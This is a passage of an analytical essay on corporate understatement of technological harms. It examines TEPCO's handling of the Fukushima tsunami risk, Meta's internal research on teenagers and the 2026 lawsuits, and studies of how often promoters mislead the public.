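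The regulator did not think the cracks were an immediate danger, and TEPCO's engineers may have agreed. If so, they hid the cracks to avoid repairs and downtime, not because they expected an accident. But everyone at TEPCO learned from the affair how damaging disclosure could be.

In TEPCO's *Reassessment of Fukushima Nuclear Accident and Outline of Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2012), a task force recalled that the company had tried to reform itself in 1998, after staff falsified data on containers for spent fuel, and again after the 2002 cover-ups. It said the reforms failed partly because managers thought they had already achieved complete nuclear safety. They didn't see the scandals as a sign that something was wrong with safety.

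### The 15.7-metre estimate

When TEPCO applied to build the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 1966, it planned for a tsunami of about 3.1 metres, the height a tsunami from Chile had reached in 1960. In 2002 it raised the figure to as much as 5.7 metres, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers and assuming that no tsunami would start along the ocean trench off Fukushima. A few months later, the government's earthquake research body said it could not rule one out there.

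In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a tsunami starting near the trench would produce a flood height of 15.7 metres. Four of the plant's six reactors stood on ground only about 10 metres above the sea. TEPCO asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the scenario, and did not protect the plant against such a flood while it waited. It gave the regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011.

On 11 March a huge earthquake struck off the coast, and a tsunami of roughly that height flooded the plant. The water cut off power to the cooling systems. Three reactors melted down, and more than 100,000 people left their homes.

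The 2008 figure was a trial calculation based on a source that TEPCO's experts doubted, although with hindsight it looks like a prediction that the company ignored. The person who assessed tsunami risk thought 5.7 metres already allowed for nearly twice the highest wave on record. In March 2025 Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives on charges of criminal negligence, because it did not think they could have foreseen such a large tsunami. So TEPCO's managers may sincerely have thought that a 15-metre wave was very unlikely.

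But they did not need to be sure, because even a small chance of a wave higher than the site would have justified watertight doors and spare generators on a hill. Engineers call a tsunami a cliff-edge risk because a wave slightly below the level of the site does little damage, while one slightly above it can disable everything at once. TEPCO's risk committee had discussed tsunamis only as a risk to the company's licences.

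### What TEPCO admitted in October 2012

The task force published its first findings on 12 October 2012. In them, TEPCO (2012) listed the underlying reasons why it had prepared so badly. Several were ordinary failings, such as complacency, too much paperwork and departments that did not talk to each other. Four were fears:

- If it disclosed its tsunami studies, it would have to shut the plant immediately.
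- If it admitted that it needed new measures against severe accidents, people might sue.
- New measures would make residents and the public more anxious and "add momentum to anti-nuclear movements".
- It might have to keep its reactors closed until the new measures were in place.

A promoter's own account of its motive is very rare. The evidence that IBM feared frightening its customers is an anecdote, and the cigarette companies feared so many things that it is hard to say which mattered. TEPCO named the reactions it had feared and connected them with particular failures, and it did so in a formal document while victims of the accident were claiming damages. Fear of losing customers to competitors is an unlikely motive, because households in its region could not then buy electricity from anyone else, although a shutdown would still have cost it a great deal of money.

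Ethyl and the cigarette companies played down a harm so that they could go on selling the product that caused it, but the admission shows that TEPCO's reassurances also got in the way of making its plants safer. The company had told people that the plants were safe as they were. If it had then built a higher sea wall, residents would have asked why the plant had been running without one, lawyers might have quoted the decision in court, and the regulator might have closed the plant until the wall was ready. TEPCO said in December 2012 that if it had recognised that it needed measures against severe accidents, it would have struggled to explain that the existing plant was "completely safe".

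So the safest course for TEPCO's reputation was to change nothing. The company finished one set of improvements in 2002, including vents for the reactor containment and power links between neighbouring reactors, and acknowledged that it then took no further measures against severe accidents. Its work after the disaster shows that some of the missing precautions were practical. By the end of August 2012 it had put 14 power-supply vehicles and two gas-turbine generators on high ground at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, its plant on the other side of the country. The task force wrote that TEPCO could have acted on what it already knew about tsunamis.

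AFP's *Japan's TEPCO admits downplaying tsunami risk* (2012) described the October document as one of the company's starkest admissions. The headline slightly overstates the admission. TEPCO wrote that it had feared disclosure and had failed to act. It did not write that anyone had privately believed a great tsunami was coming, and in December it said the root cause was a judgment that such a tsunami would not happen. It also didn't name anyone who had felt this fear, which raises the problem of collective intent that troubled the judges in the cigarette case. Still, a company that calls its plant safe while withholding a 15.7-metre tsunami estimate is telling a half-truth, even if it doubts the estimate.

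TEPCO wrote all this after the disaster, when other investigations had already exposed much of it and the company wanted to restart Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Most of the October document's attachments describe new safety equipment there. A company in that position gains from looking contrite and reformed, so the confession was less against its interests than it seems. Fear of the public is also a fairly flattering motive, because it shifts some of the blame to nervous residents and the courts. TEPCO's proposed remedies fit this reading. It responded to the fear of lawsuits by asking for a new legal framework, and to the fear of alarming people by promising better "risk communication".

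### Restarting Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO's 2012 confession was also incomplete. That December, the company blamed its poor announcements during the accident on misread facts, slowness and the time spent consulting outside bodies. In 2016 it admitted that its president had told staff in March 2011 not to use the word "meltdown". Officials in Niigata, the prefecture where TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant is located, had been pressing the company about this for years.

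Japan's new nuclear regulator approved the safety design of two reactors at the plant in December 2017. In 2021 it barred TEPCO from running them, after an employee entered the control room with a colleague's pass and intruder detection equipment stopped working. It lifted the ban in December 2023.

In a 2025 survey of residents by Niigata prefecture, about 60% of respondents did not think the conditions for a restart were in place, and nearly 70% were worried about TEPCO running the plant. The governor still approved the restart that November, and the prefectural assembly backed the decision in December. TEPCO started reactor 6 on 21 January 2026, its first reactor to run in almost fourteen years. It shut the reactor down within two days because of an alarm in the control-rod equipment, and restarted it on 9 February.

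## Social media, from internal research to the courtroom

TEPCO eventually admitted which reactions it had feared, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made no such admission about harm to teenagers. Outsiders know what Meta's staff thought because a former employee copied documents in 2021 and lawyers suing the company later obtained more. The employee and the lawyers could choose which pages the public saw first.

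### The surveys leaked in 2021

In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported on studies by Instagram's own researchers. Its source was Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Instagram's parent company, then called Facebook. The researchers had run focus groups, diary studies and online surveys in 2019 and 2020. One project combined interviews with 40 teenagers and a survey of about 2,500 in the United States and Britain.

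A slide from 2019 read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." In a later slide, 32% of girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced those thoughts to Instagram.

Pratiti Raychoudhury, Meta's head of research, replied that the newspaper had used the slides selectively. The 32% was a share of girls with body image problems, not of all girls. The researchers asked about twelve difficulties, including loneliness, anxiety and sadness. For eleven of them, more of the affected girls said Instagram made things better than said it made things worse. About 1% of all teenagers surveyed reported suicidal thoughts that they felt had started on Instagram.

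Raychoudhury was right about the "one in three", although the mistake was on Meta's own slide. But her eleven favourable results are no stronger than the unfavourable one, because the surveys asked teenagers what they thought Instagram did to them and had no comparison group. A girl who feels bad about her body can't easily know how she would have felt without the app. If that is a reason to reject the finding on body image, it also applies to the favourable findings on loneliness and sadness.

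Executives had given the public a more positive account. In March 2021, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a House committee that, according to research he had seen, using social apps to connect with other people can benefit mental health. In May, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told reporters that the app's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". Two senators asked for the internal research that August. The company did not provide it, saying that confidentiality helped its staff discuss problems frankly. The Atomic Energy Commission had defended its secrecy about the Fermi reactor on similar grounds.

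The Journal reported that a 2020 presentation to Zuckerberg cited the Instagram research. If he remembered it, his answer to Congress was a half-truth, since he mentioned the good news and left out the bad. Mosseri's remark is harder to fault. An app's effect on the average teenager can be small even if it makes some teenagers much worse, just as machines could create many jobs while ruining a town like Altoona. But a parent who heard "quite small" would not have guessed that Instagram's researchers had identified a group of girls who said the app hurt them.

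### Project Mercury

The later documents became public in November 2025, in a court filing by lawyers for American school districts suing Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the filing's main example, a study code-named Project Mercury. In 2020, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

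This design was better than the surveys because it measured how people felt after a change instead of asking them to guess the cause. According to the filing, Meta then stopped further work and told its staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the result. One researcher disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that keeping quiet would resemble tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad". The lawyers also allege that Meta told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

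Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said that the lawyers had relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions" and that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed. According to Legal Reader, he said that Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that it failed. People who have heard that Facebook is bad for them may expect to feel better without it, and may then report that they do. Researchers cannot use a placebo, because participants know whether they are using Facebook.

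This is a real problem, and Stone did not invent it for the lawsuit, since the "media narrative" complaint in the internal papers seems to be the same objection, made at the time. The answer to Congress may also have been narrowly accurate, because Mercury, as the lawyers describe it, studied Facebook users in general and not teenage girls. But a candid answer would have mentioned that the company had run an experiment, got an unfavourable result and doubted the method. The documents behind the filing were not public when the lawyers submitted it, so outsiders could not check the sample, the size of the effect or the surrounding pages.

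In the same year as Mercury, Meta worked with outside academics on a far larger experiment of the same kind, and they published results that were mildly unfavourable to the company.

### What independent research supports

Researchers usually report these effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ. An improvement of 0.05 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of well-being to about the 52nd.

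In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. In the larger experiment with Meta, before the 2020 election, about 20,000 Facebook users and 15,000 Instagram users left for either six weeks or one. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, although the researchers called that analysis exploratory.

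Expectation effects could explain some of this, but they are less likely to explain the findings of *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. The study uses the fact that Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, when hardly anyone had heard that it might be harmful. The study's weakness is its age, because Facebook in 2005 was a directory of college students, with no endless feed of videos.

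Other researchers read the evidence differently. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has damaged a generation, objected that he had mixed very short breaks from social media, which may cause something like withdrawal, with longer breaks that help. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski examined surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population.

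These estimates differ less than the dispute over them suggests. Ferguson's average is almost identical to the one from the 2018 experiment. Researchers disagree partly about whether an effect of that size is real and partly about whether it matters. The evidence supports moderate confidence that social media does adults a small amount of harm on average. The evidence for children is weaker because few of the experiments included anyone under 18.

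### Why this case is harder than lead or cigarettes

Cigarettes had a far larger effect on their users. In Doll and Hill's 1950 figures, the odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among men with lung cancer as among the other patients. An effect that large is hard to attribute to flaws in a study, but an effect of 0.05 standard deviations could come from expectations, the choice of questions, or which participants dropped out.

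The harm from social media also varies much more from person to person than the harm from lead. Lead is toxic to everyone, and a doctor can measure it in a blood sample. When Ine Beyens and colleagues followed 63 Dutch adolescents for a 2020 study, 46% tended to feel better after scrolling through social media, 10% felt worse, and the rest felt no different. That sample is tiny, but if responses do vary this much, an average is misleading. If an app did serious harm (say 0.8 standard deviations) to one user in twenty and none to anyone else, the average effect would be only 0.04 standard deviations. So the experiments neither show nor rule out that Instagram does grave harm to a minority.

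The best evidence about such a minority would be the companies' records of what each user saw and for how long. Some of Instagram's internal surveys matched people's answers with these records. Outside researchers usually have to ask users how much time they spend, and users estimate it poorly. Even the academics who worked with Meta in 2020 depended on its cooperation. Michael Wagner, the project's appointed observer, thought the research was rigorous but called the arrangement "independence by permission". By contrast, Patterson could build his own laboratory and measure lead without Ethyl's cooperation.

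This makes strategic understatement harder to prove than it was with tobacco. When a Reynolds chemist called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming", he was describing what most experts would soon accept. But a Meta researcher who thought Instagram harmed some girls might have been right or wrong, and a manager who disagreed might have been sincere.

### Comparing technology money with tobacco money

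The employee who mentioned "cigs" was comparing concealment. Abdalla and Abdalla (2021), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, made a broader comparison, between the tobacco industry's funding of academics and that of fourteen large technology companies, including Facebook and Google. They took four purposes from the history of tobacco and looked for parallels:

- to make the company look socially responsible
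- to influence events and decisions at universities
- to influence which questions scientists study
- to find sympathetic academics whom the company can use

They found that at least two of the companies had been top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, every year since 2015. Between 2015 and 2019, all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics or fairness had an organiser with a current or recent connection to one of the companies. The exception, a workshop on financial services, had four organisers from banks. Google had sponsored FAccT, a conference on the social effects of technology, in each of the three years they checked. Leaked documents also showed Google's public relations staff telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone".

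The paper covers research on artificial intelligence and its ethics, so it is not direct evidence about studies of teenagers and Instagram. It counts connections and does not test whether the funded researchers reached conclusions more favorable to the companies. The Abdallas acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect and that they cannot prove the technology companies intended to influence academia without internal files like those from the cigarette companies. They argue that industry money distorts research whatever the donor intends.

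They also acknowledge that they chose tobacco partly to "leverage the negative gut reaction" it produces. This weakens their comparison, because a reader's disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about anyone else. Technology companies have ordinary reasons to pay for machine-learning research, since they use the results and hire the students, whereas the research that the tobacco committee funded was of little use for making cigarettes. The Abdallas also compare Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to Congress with the Frank Statement of 1954, but the two are alike mainly in what they left out. Zuckerberg said that his company "didn't do enough" to prevent abuse, while the tobacco companies said their products were not injurious.

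The comparison is more useful as a reason to ask who paid for a study. Google used the same reasoning when it dismissed a campaign group's critical research because Oracle, a rival, had funded the group.

In their filing, the school districts allege conduct closer to the tobacco companies' methods. According to Insurance Journal, their lawyers say TikTok sponsored the National PTA, an American association of parents and teachers, and that TikTok officials then boasted internally that the PTA would "do whatever we want going forward in the fall". If the quotation is fair, TikTok was paying to use the reputation of a group that parents trusted, much as Hill & Knowlton had used the reputations of scientists.

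### The trials of 2026

American law generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, so the plaintiffs sued over design features, such as endless feeds and autoplaying videos, and over what the companies had said about safety. The first two juries reached verdicts on consecutive days in March 2026.

On 24 March a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law. Fortune (2026) reported that the jurors agreed Meta had made false or misleading statements and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms and about effects on children's mental health. Meta's lawyers had argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful content. According to Quartz, the $375 million penalty was based on 37,500 violations of each of two provisions, at the maximum of $5,000 per violation. One juror said the number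 of violations reflected the jury's estimate of how many teenagers in the state might have been affected. The state had asked for about $2 billion.

This verdict is the strongest official finding that Meta understated harm. But it covers sexual exploitation as well as mental health, and the evidence on the two is very different. Nobody disputes that exploitation harms children. The jury also did not need to decide why Meta had misled people, so the verdict does not establish that the company feared a backlash.

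In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treating young people. That brought the total to $942 million, a small fraction of Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

The Los Angeles verdict came on 25 March. A 20-year-old woman, known in court as KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming her, and awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and that Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July.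 YouTube said it would appeal too. Meta's spokesperson repeated that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

Meta says that depression is complicated, as the cigarette companies often said of cancer. Meta has better grounds for saying so, but the claim does not refute the jury's finding, because an app can be a substantial factor in one person's illness without being the only cause and without harming the average user.

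The trial most directly about understatement ended without a decision. In August four states took Meta to trial before a federal judge in Oakland, California, mainly over whether the company had hidden or played down harm to minors. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. Mosseri had just begun to defend the company's record when the two sides settled. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026) reports a $17 billion deal with 47 states. Meta agreed to daily time limits for children, no notifications during school hours, better age checks and less prominent "like" counts. Tennessee's separate trial, in which Meta's internal documents were central, also ended in a settlement.

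The individual cases have gone the same way. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that the court had chosen two more teenagers' cases to follow KGM's, but those teenagers either settled or dropped their claims. The first school district chosen for trial settled with every company. Jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, over the claims of two other teenagers, began on 28 October. Meta settled with the second teenager two days later, and Snap, the last defendant, settled with both on 2 November.

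A second New Mexico case, over a different dispute, led to a much larger penalty against Meta. A jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times about subjects including data privacy, hate speech and misinformation. In October a judge set the penalty at $25 billion, and Meta said it would appeal that too. Thousands of lawsuits over harm to young users were still pending at the end of October.

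## How often promoters understate harm

The lawsuits against Meta have not yet established what its managers privately believed about teenagers, though they may eventually. The evidence in the older cases is also uneven. The table compares all five cases on the four conditions for strategic understatement: private belief, a milder public statement, intent, and fear of the reaction. Nuclear power has two rows because the evidence against the AEC has different weaknesses from the evidence against TEPCO.

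| Case | What the promoter knew | What it told the public | Evidence of motive | How long the gap lasted | Meets all four? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol (danger to workers) | The undiluted additive was killing workers | Midgley washed his hands in it and said he ran no risk | Strong: Kettering recalled that the directors were "very much afraid" | About a year, from the first deaths in September 1923 until the Bayway deaths made news | Yes |
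| Automation | Machines replaced workers on particular production lines | Machines create more jobs than they destroy | Weak: a second-hand story about IBM's sales executives | No gap shown | No |
| Cigarettes | By 1962 a Reynolds chemist called the evidence of harm "overwhelming" | Nobody had proved that smoking causes disease | Strong: internal papers on lawsuits, regulation and public relations | About 37 years, until 1999 | Yes |
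| Nuclear power (AEC, 1965) | One estimate of deaths in the worst accident had risen from 3,400 to 45,000 | The consequences could be "substantially more" than in the 1957 study | Strong: officials warned each other that opponents would quote the figures | At most 15 years | Yes, on the size of an accident |
| Nuclear power (TEPCO) | A trial calculation gave a tsunami of 15.7 metres | The plant was safe | Strong: TEPCO's own account in 2012 | About three years | No: managers may have doubted the calculation |
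| Social media (Meta) | Surveys and an experiment suggested harm to some users | The effect on teenagers was probably "quite small" | Weak: Meta has admitted no such fear | About two years for the surveys, five for the experiment | Not proved |

Ethyl, the cigarette companies and the AEC meet the full test. The cigarette companies qualify even though they were mainly protecting their sales, because they also feared lawsuits and regulation. The finding against Ethyl does not cover exhaust fumes, and the finding against the AEC does not cover how likely an accident was.

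### Why three out of five is not a base rate

That is three of the five industries, or 60%. This is not a reliable estimate of how often promoters in general understate harm, because historians study leaded petrol and cigarettes for the deaths they caused and rarely study what the makers of harmless products concealed. Automation is a partial exception, since it is in the table because of a fear that mostly didn't come true, and it is also the clearest failure of the test.

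The evidence has a similar bias. Most of the cigarette companies' internal papers and many of Meta's became public through lawsuits, and TEPCO confessed after a disaster. A company whose product hurts nobody seldom has to release its internal documents, so outsiders rarely see evidence that a company was honest in private.

Historians can greatly overestimate how often promoters understate harm if they study only technologies whose internal company papers have become public. Suppose companies launch 100 technologies and understate the harms of 30. Internal papers become public for 20 of those 30, because people were hurt and sued, but for only 2 of the other 70, because nobody had much reason to look. A historian who reads all the available papers will find that companies understated the harms of 20 of the 22 technologies, or 91%, although the true rate is 30%.

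Reading the files more carefully won't fix this. In the example, papers are about 23 times as likely to surface for a technology whose harm was understated as for any other. If papers surfaced at the same rates but companies had understated the harm of only 10 of the 100 technologies, the historian would still estimate about 72%. If they had understated it for 60, the estimate would be about 97%. Five cases are too few to tell these situations apart. To recover the true share, the historian would need to know how likely papers are to surface in each group, and nobody knows that for real technologies.

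The example also contains ten technologies whose promoters understated the harm and were not caught. Some real companies work hard to avoid being caught. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) describes lawyers who advised British American Tobacco not to do research in Canada, Germany or Brazil, among other places, because plaintiffs might find it useful there. So historians can overestimate the share of promoters who understate harm and still miss many who did.

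### Catalogues of tactics

The same paper by Legg and colleagues is the broadest survey of how companies influence science. They found 68 texts by searching three databases, following up references and asking experts for recommendations. They coded the texts line by line and sorted the results into 5 broad strategies, 19 narrower ones and 64 detailed ones. Eight industries, including alcohol and tobacco, appeared often enough to include, and each used at least four of the five broad strategies.

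The eight-out-of-eight result follows largely from the method, so it is weak evidence of a very high base rate. The researchers searched for texts about corporate influence on science, and they left out industries such as banking and tanning for lack of detail, not because those industries had clean records. They also counted an industry as using a strategy even if the texts described only a few companies using it.

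Their results follow the same pattern as the invented example. They found all 19 of the narrower strategies in tobacco and 18 in chemicals, but only 12 in mining and other extractive industries and 10 in gambling. They attribute the difference partly to lawsuits, which have released far more documents from some industries than from others, and they warn that a blank cell is not evidence that an industry didn't use a strategy. A later study, *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*, applied their model to tobacco, already the best-documented industry on the list, by examining a research foundation funded by Philip Morris International. It concluded that the model needed further testing.

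Goldberg and Vandenberg compared the tobacco, coal and sugar industries with Syngenta, which makes the weedkiller atrazine, and the Marshall Institute, a think tank that played down global warming. They chose all five for their destructive effects and because good documentation already existed. They listed 28 tactics, and five of these appeared in every case:

- attacking the design of unfavourable studies
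- recruiting reputable supporters
- misrepresenting data
- using exaggerated or absolute language
- influencing government

They argue that these five are the most effective tactics and the strongest sign of manufactured doubt. Their evidence doesn't show this, because they didn't study campaigns that failed or companies that were telling the truth. A company facing a false accusation would also criticise the study, find respected experts to defend it and lobby the government. Motorola did the first two in 1994, and its main scientific objection was fair. Misrepresenting data is a better sign of manufactured doubt, because an honest company has no need to do it.

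Goldberg and Vandenberg accept that some of the tactics have legitimate uses and that they could not always determine intent. They also call legal discovery "essential" to all five of their cases. Both catalogues describe how companies mislead people, but neither can provide a base rate because neither samples companies regardless of whether they misled anyone.

### What happens when companies pay for research

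Research on funding has the advantage of a comparison group. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. Of the 31 reviews by people with links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Of the other 75, 10 (13%) did. The difference remained after Barnes and Bero accounted for each review's quality, topic, date and peer-review status.

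This gap is very large, but it comes from the industry where one would most expect it. It also doesn't show that the reviewers were insincere, because Hill & Knowlton had looked for scientists who already doubted the case against cigarettes. Sincere doubters with grants would produce the same numbers.

A much broader review, Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers covered more than 8,000 trials.

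| Outcome | Company-funded studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the product works | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 times as likely | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 times as likely | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 times as likely | 0.70 to 0.98 |

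The first row implies that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 company-funded studies would. This bias is substantial, but far smaller than the one in the passive-smoking reviews.

The figure on harms is the most relevant one here, but it is also the least useful because it rests on only four papers and has a very wide confidence interval. Company-funded studies could be anywhere from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as other studies to give a reassuring result on safety. Cochrane describes the harms results as "similar", which overstates what such thin evidence can show.

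The last row comes closest to strategic understatement because it compares what a study found with how its authors summed it up, but they may have been sincerely optimistic. The company-funded studies were not badly run by the usual standards, and they were more often properly blinded, meaning that people did not know who was getting which treatment. The bias must come from something the standard checks miss, perhaps the choice of question or of the treatment used for comparison.

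*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). The 92% rate could arise mostly without dishonesty, because companies pay for big trials of drugs that they already expect to work, and doctors probably cite successes more than failures.

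These studies all measure how published conclusions vary with funding, but nobody can tell from published papers alone what the promoters privately believed. The studies also leave out executives and press officers, who provide much of the corporate reassurance.

### Early warnings and false alarms

Other researchers have started with warnings about a technology and examined what followed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) contained 14 case studies on subjects such as asbestos and the collapse of fisheries. The agency asked experts to date the first warnings, describe how people used or ignored them, and set out the costs and benefits. edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows* adds that the experts had to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times", which should have limited hindsight. A second volume added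 20 more cases, including leaded petrol, according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*.

Nearly all the cases concern correct warnings that people ignored, so the volumes cannot show how often this happens. They also mostly examine how societies responded to warnings, and promoters' conduct is only part of that response. The preface to the first volume, quoted in the European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*, suggested that a lack of political will had mattered even more than a lack of trusted information. If so, more candid promoters would have prevented less of the harm than one might hope.

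The editors of the first volume did look for cases of the opposite kind, in which a government acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They invited industry to suggest some and found none that were suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted four:

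- the American programme to vaccinate everyone against swine flu in 1976
- warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, required from 1977
- American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation
- a 1971 decision to plant extra corn because officials expected a crop disease to return

Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with swine flu, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the catastrophic pandemic of 1918, so the government set aside $135 million for vaccines. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the vaccination programme itself led to some deaths.

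Hansen and Tickner judged that about a third of the 88 cases involved real risks and that about another third were still uncertain. They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". But their definition of a false alarm is very hard to meet. A government must have regulated the supposed danger, and scientists must since have become at least 67% confident that it doesn't exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which most people would consider a clear false alarm, fails the first requirement because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

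Hansen and Tickner don't count nuclear fears as a false alarm, arguing that critics of nuclear power also had to consider radioactive waste and the high cost of the electricity. Cost is a good reason not to build a reactor, but it isn't evidence that people were right to fear an accident. When the classification first appeared, Cox objected more broadly in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that it labelled highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values.

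With a looser definition, false alarms are common. Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes a book in which the sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 public warnings about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. With a generation of later evidence, he judged that 18 were valid and 13 were not. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from government officials or campaigners. The amount of publicity a warning received was unrelated to whether it was valid.

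Mazur found that 13 of 31 warnings (42%) were mistaken, compared with fewer than 5% of Hansen and Tickner's 88 cases. Mazur's sample is small and old, but his figure is the better guide to how often alarms are mistaken, because he started with warnings in general, whether or not a government had acted on them. When an alarm is mistaken, a promoter who tells people not to worry is right. Some of those promoters will also believe what they say, and others would have said it whatever they believed. Neither study looked at what promoters privately thought.

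### Companies that report bad news

According to EPA's *Basic Information*, American chemical companies must by law tell the agency within 30 days about new, unpublished evidence that one of their chemicals may pose a substantial risk. The agency received about 16,500 such reports between 1977 and September 2006, or more than 500 a year.

These reports balance the tobacco papers by showing that companies routinely disclosed bad news. We still can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many reports the companies should have made. In 1991 the agency set up a one-time programme to encourage companies to search their files for studies they had never reported. EPA (1991) noted companies' complaints that very high penalties discouraged them from looking through old studies and turning them in.

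The public may not hear about a harm even when a company reports it to the regulator. The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021) found that the EPA had posted 481 such reports from companies in 2017 but stopped releasing them in January 2019.

### Asilomar

The first genetic engineers voluntarily raised the alarm about their own work. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can cause tumours in rodents, and other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped. Berg postponed the experiment.

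In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments until they understood the hazards better. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that some experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as laboratories gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen.

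These scientists were promoters, since their careers depended on the technique. They publicly warned that it might cause harm, although they could not be sure, and if anything they overstated the danger.

Asilomar is still a limited guide to what companies will do. The pause lasted about seven months, and the scientists had no product on the market, no shareholders and no injured customers. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep politicians from intervening, so fear of a backlash can lead to candour as well as understatement. One objection, printed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977), was that the whole public ran the major risks, so the decision to go ahead had to be a public one.

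Selection bias also affects the examples of good conduct. People still talk about Asilomar partly because it was unusual. A scientist who drops a dangerous experiment without telling anyone leaves even less of a record than a company that hides one.

### What can be said about frequency

Promoters in at least three major industries have strategically understated harms, including fatal poisoning and lung cancer, and the cigarette industry did so for decades. Researchers have documented related misuse of science in at least eight industries. The practice is common enough that a promoter's reassurance shouldn't settle a question of safety by itself. Any percentage would be a guess, because the evidence is compatible with promoters understating the harms of one technology in ten or of most technologies.

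The cases suggest three conditions that make understatement more likely, although there are so few cases that these are hypotheses. The first is that outsiders cannot easily see the harm. Lead builds up in the body for years, and Meta holds the best records of what its users see, whereas everyone in Altoona knew that the railway had stopped hiring. The second is that the product is already on sale. A cigarette company that admitted the danger in 1965 would have given evidence to everyone who had smoked its products since the 1930s, but Berg had no customers to compensate. The third, suggested by TEPCO's case, is that fixing a problem would amount to admitting it.

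Legal duties to report evidence of harm probably help, judging by the thousands of reports from chemical companies. But a severe penalty for reporting an old study late gives managers a reason not to search their old files. If they don't search, their spokesman can sincerely say that he knows of no evidence of harm.

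## What understatement did to later credibility

A company that hides a harm risks losing credibility as well as being fined by a regulator. If people stop believing the company, it can't reassure them even when it is right.

### Which industries people believe

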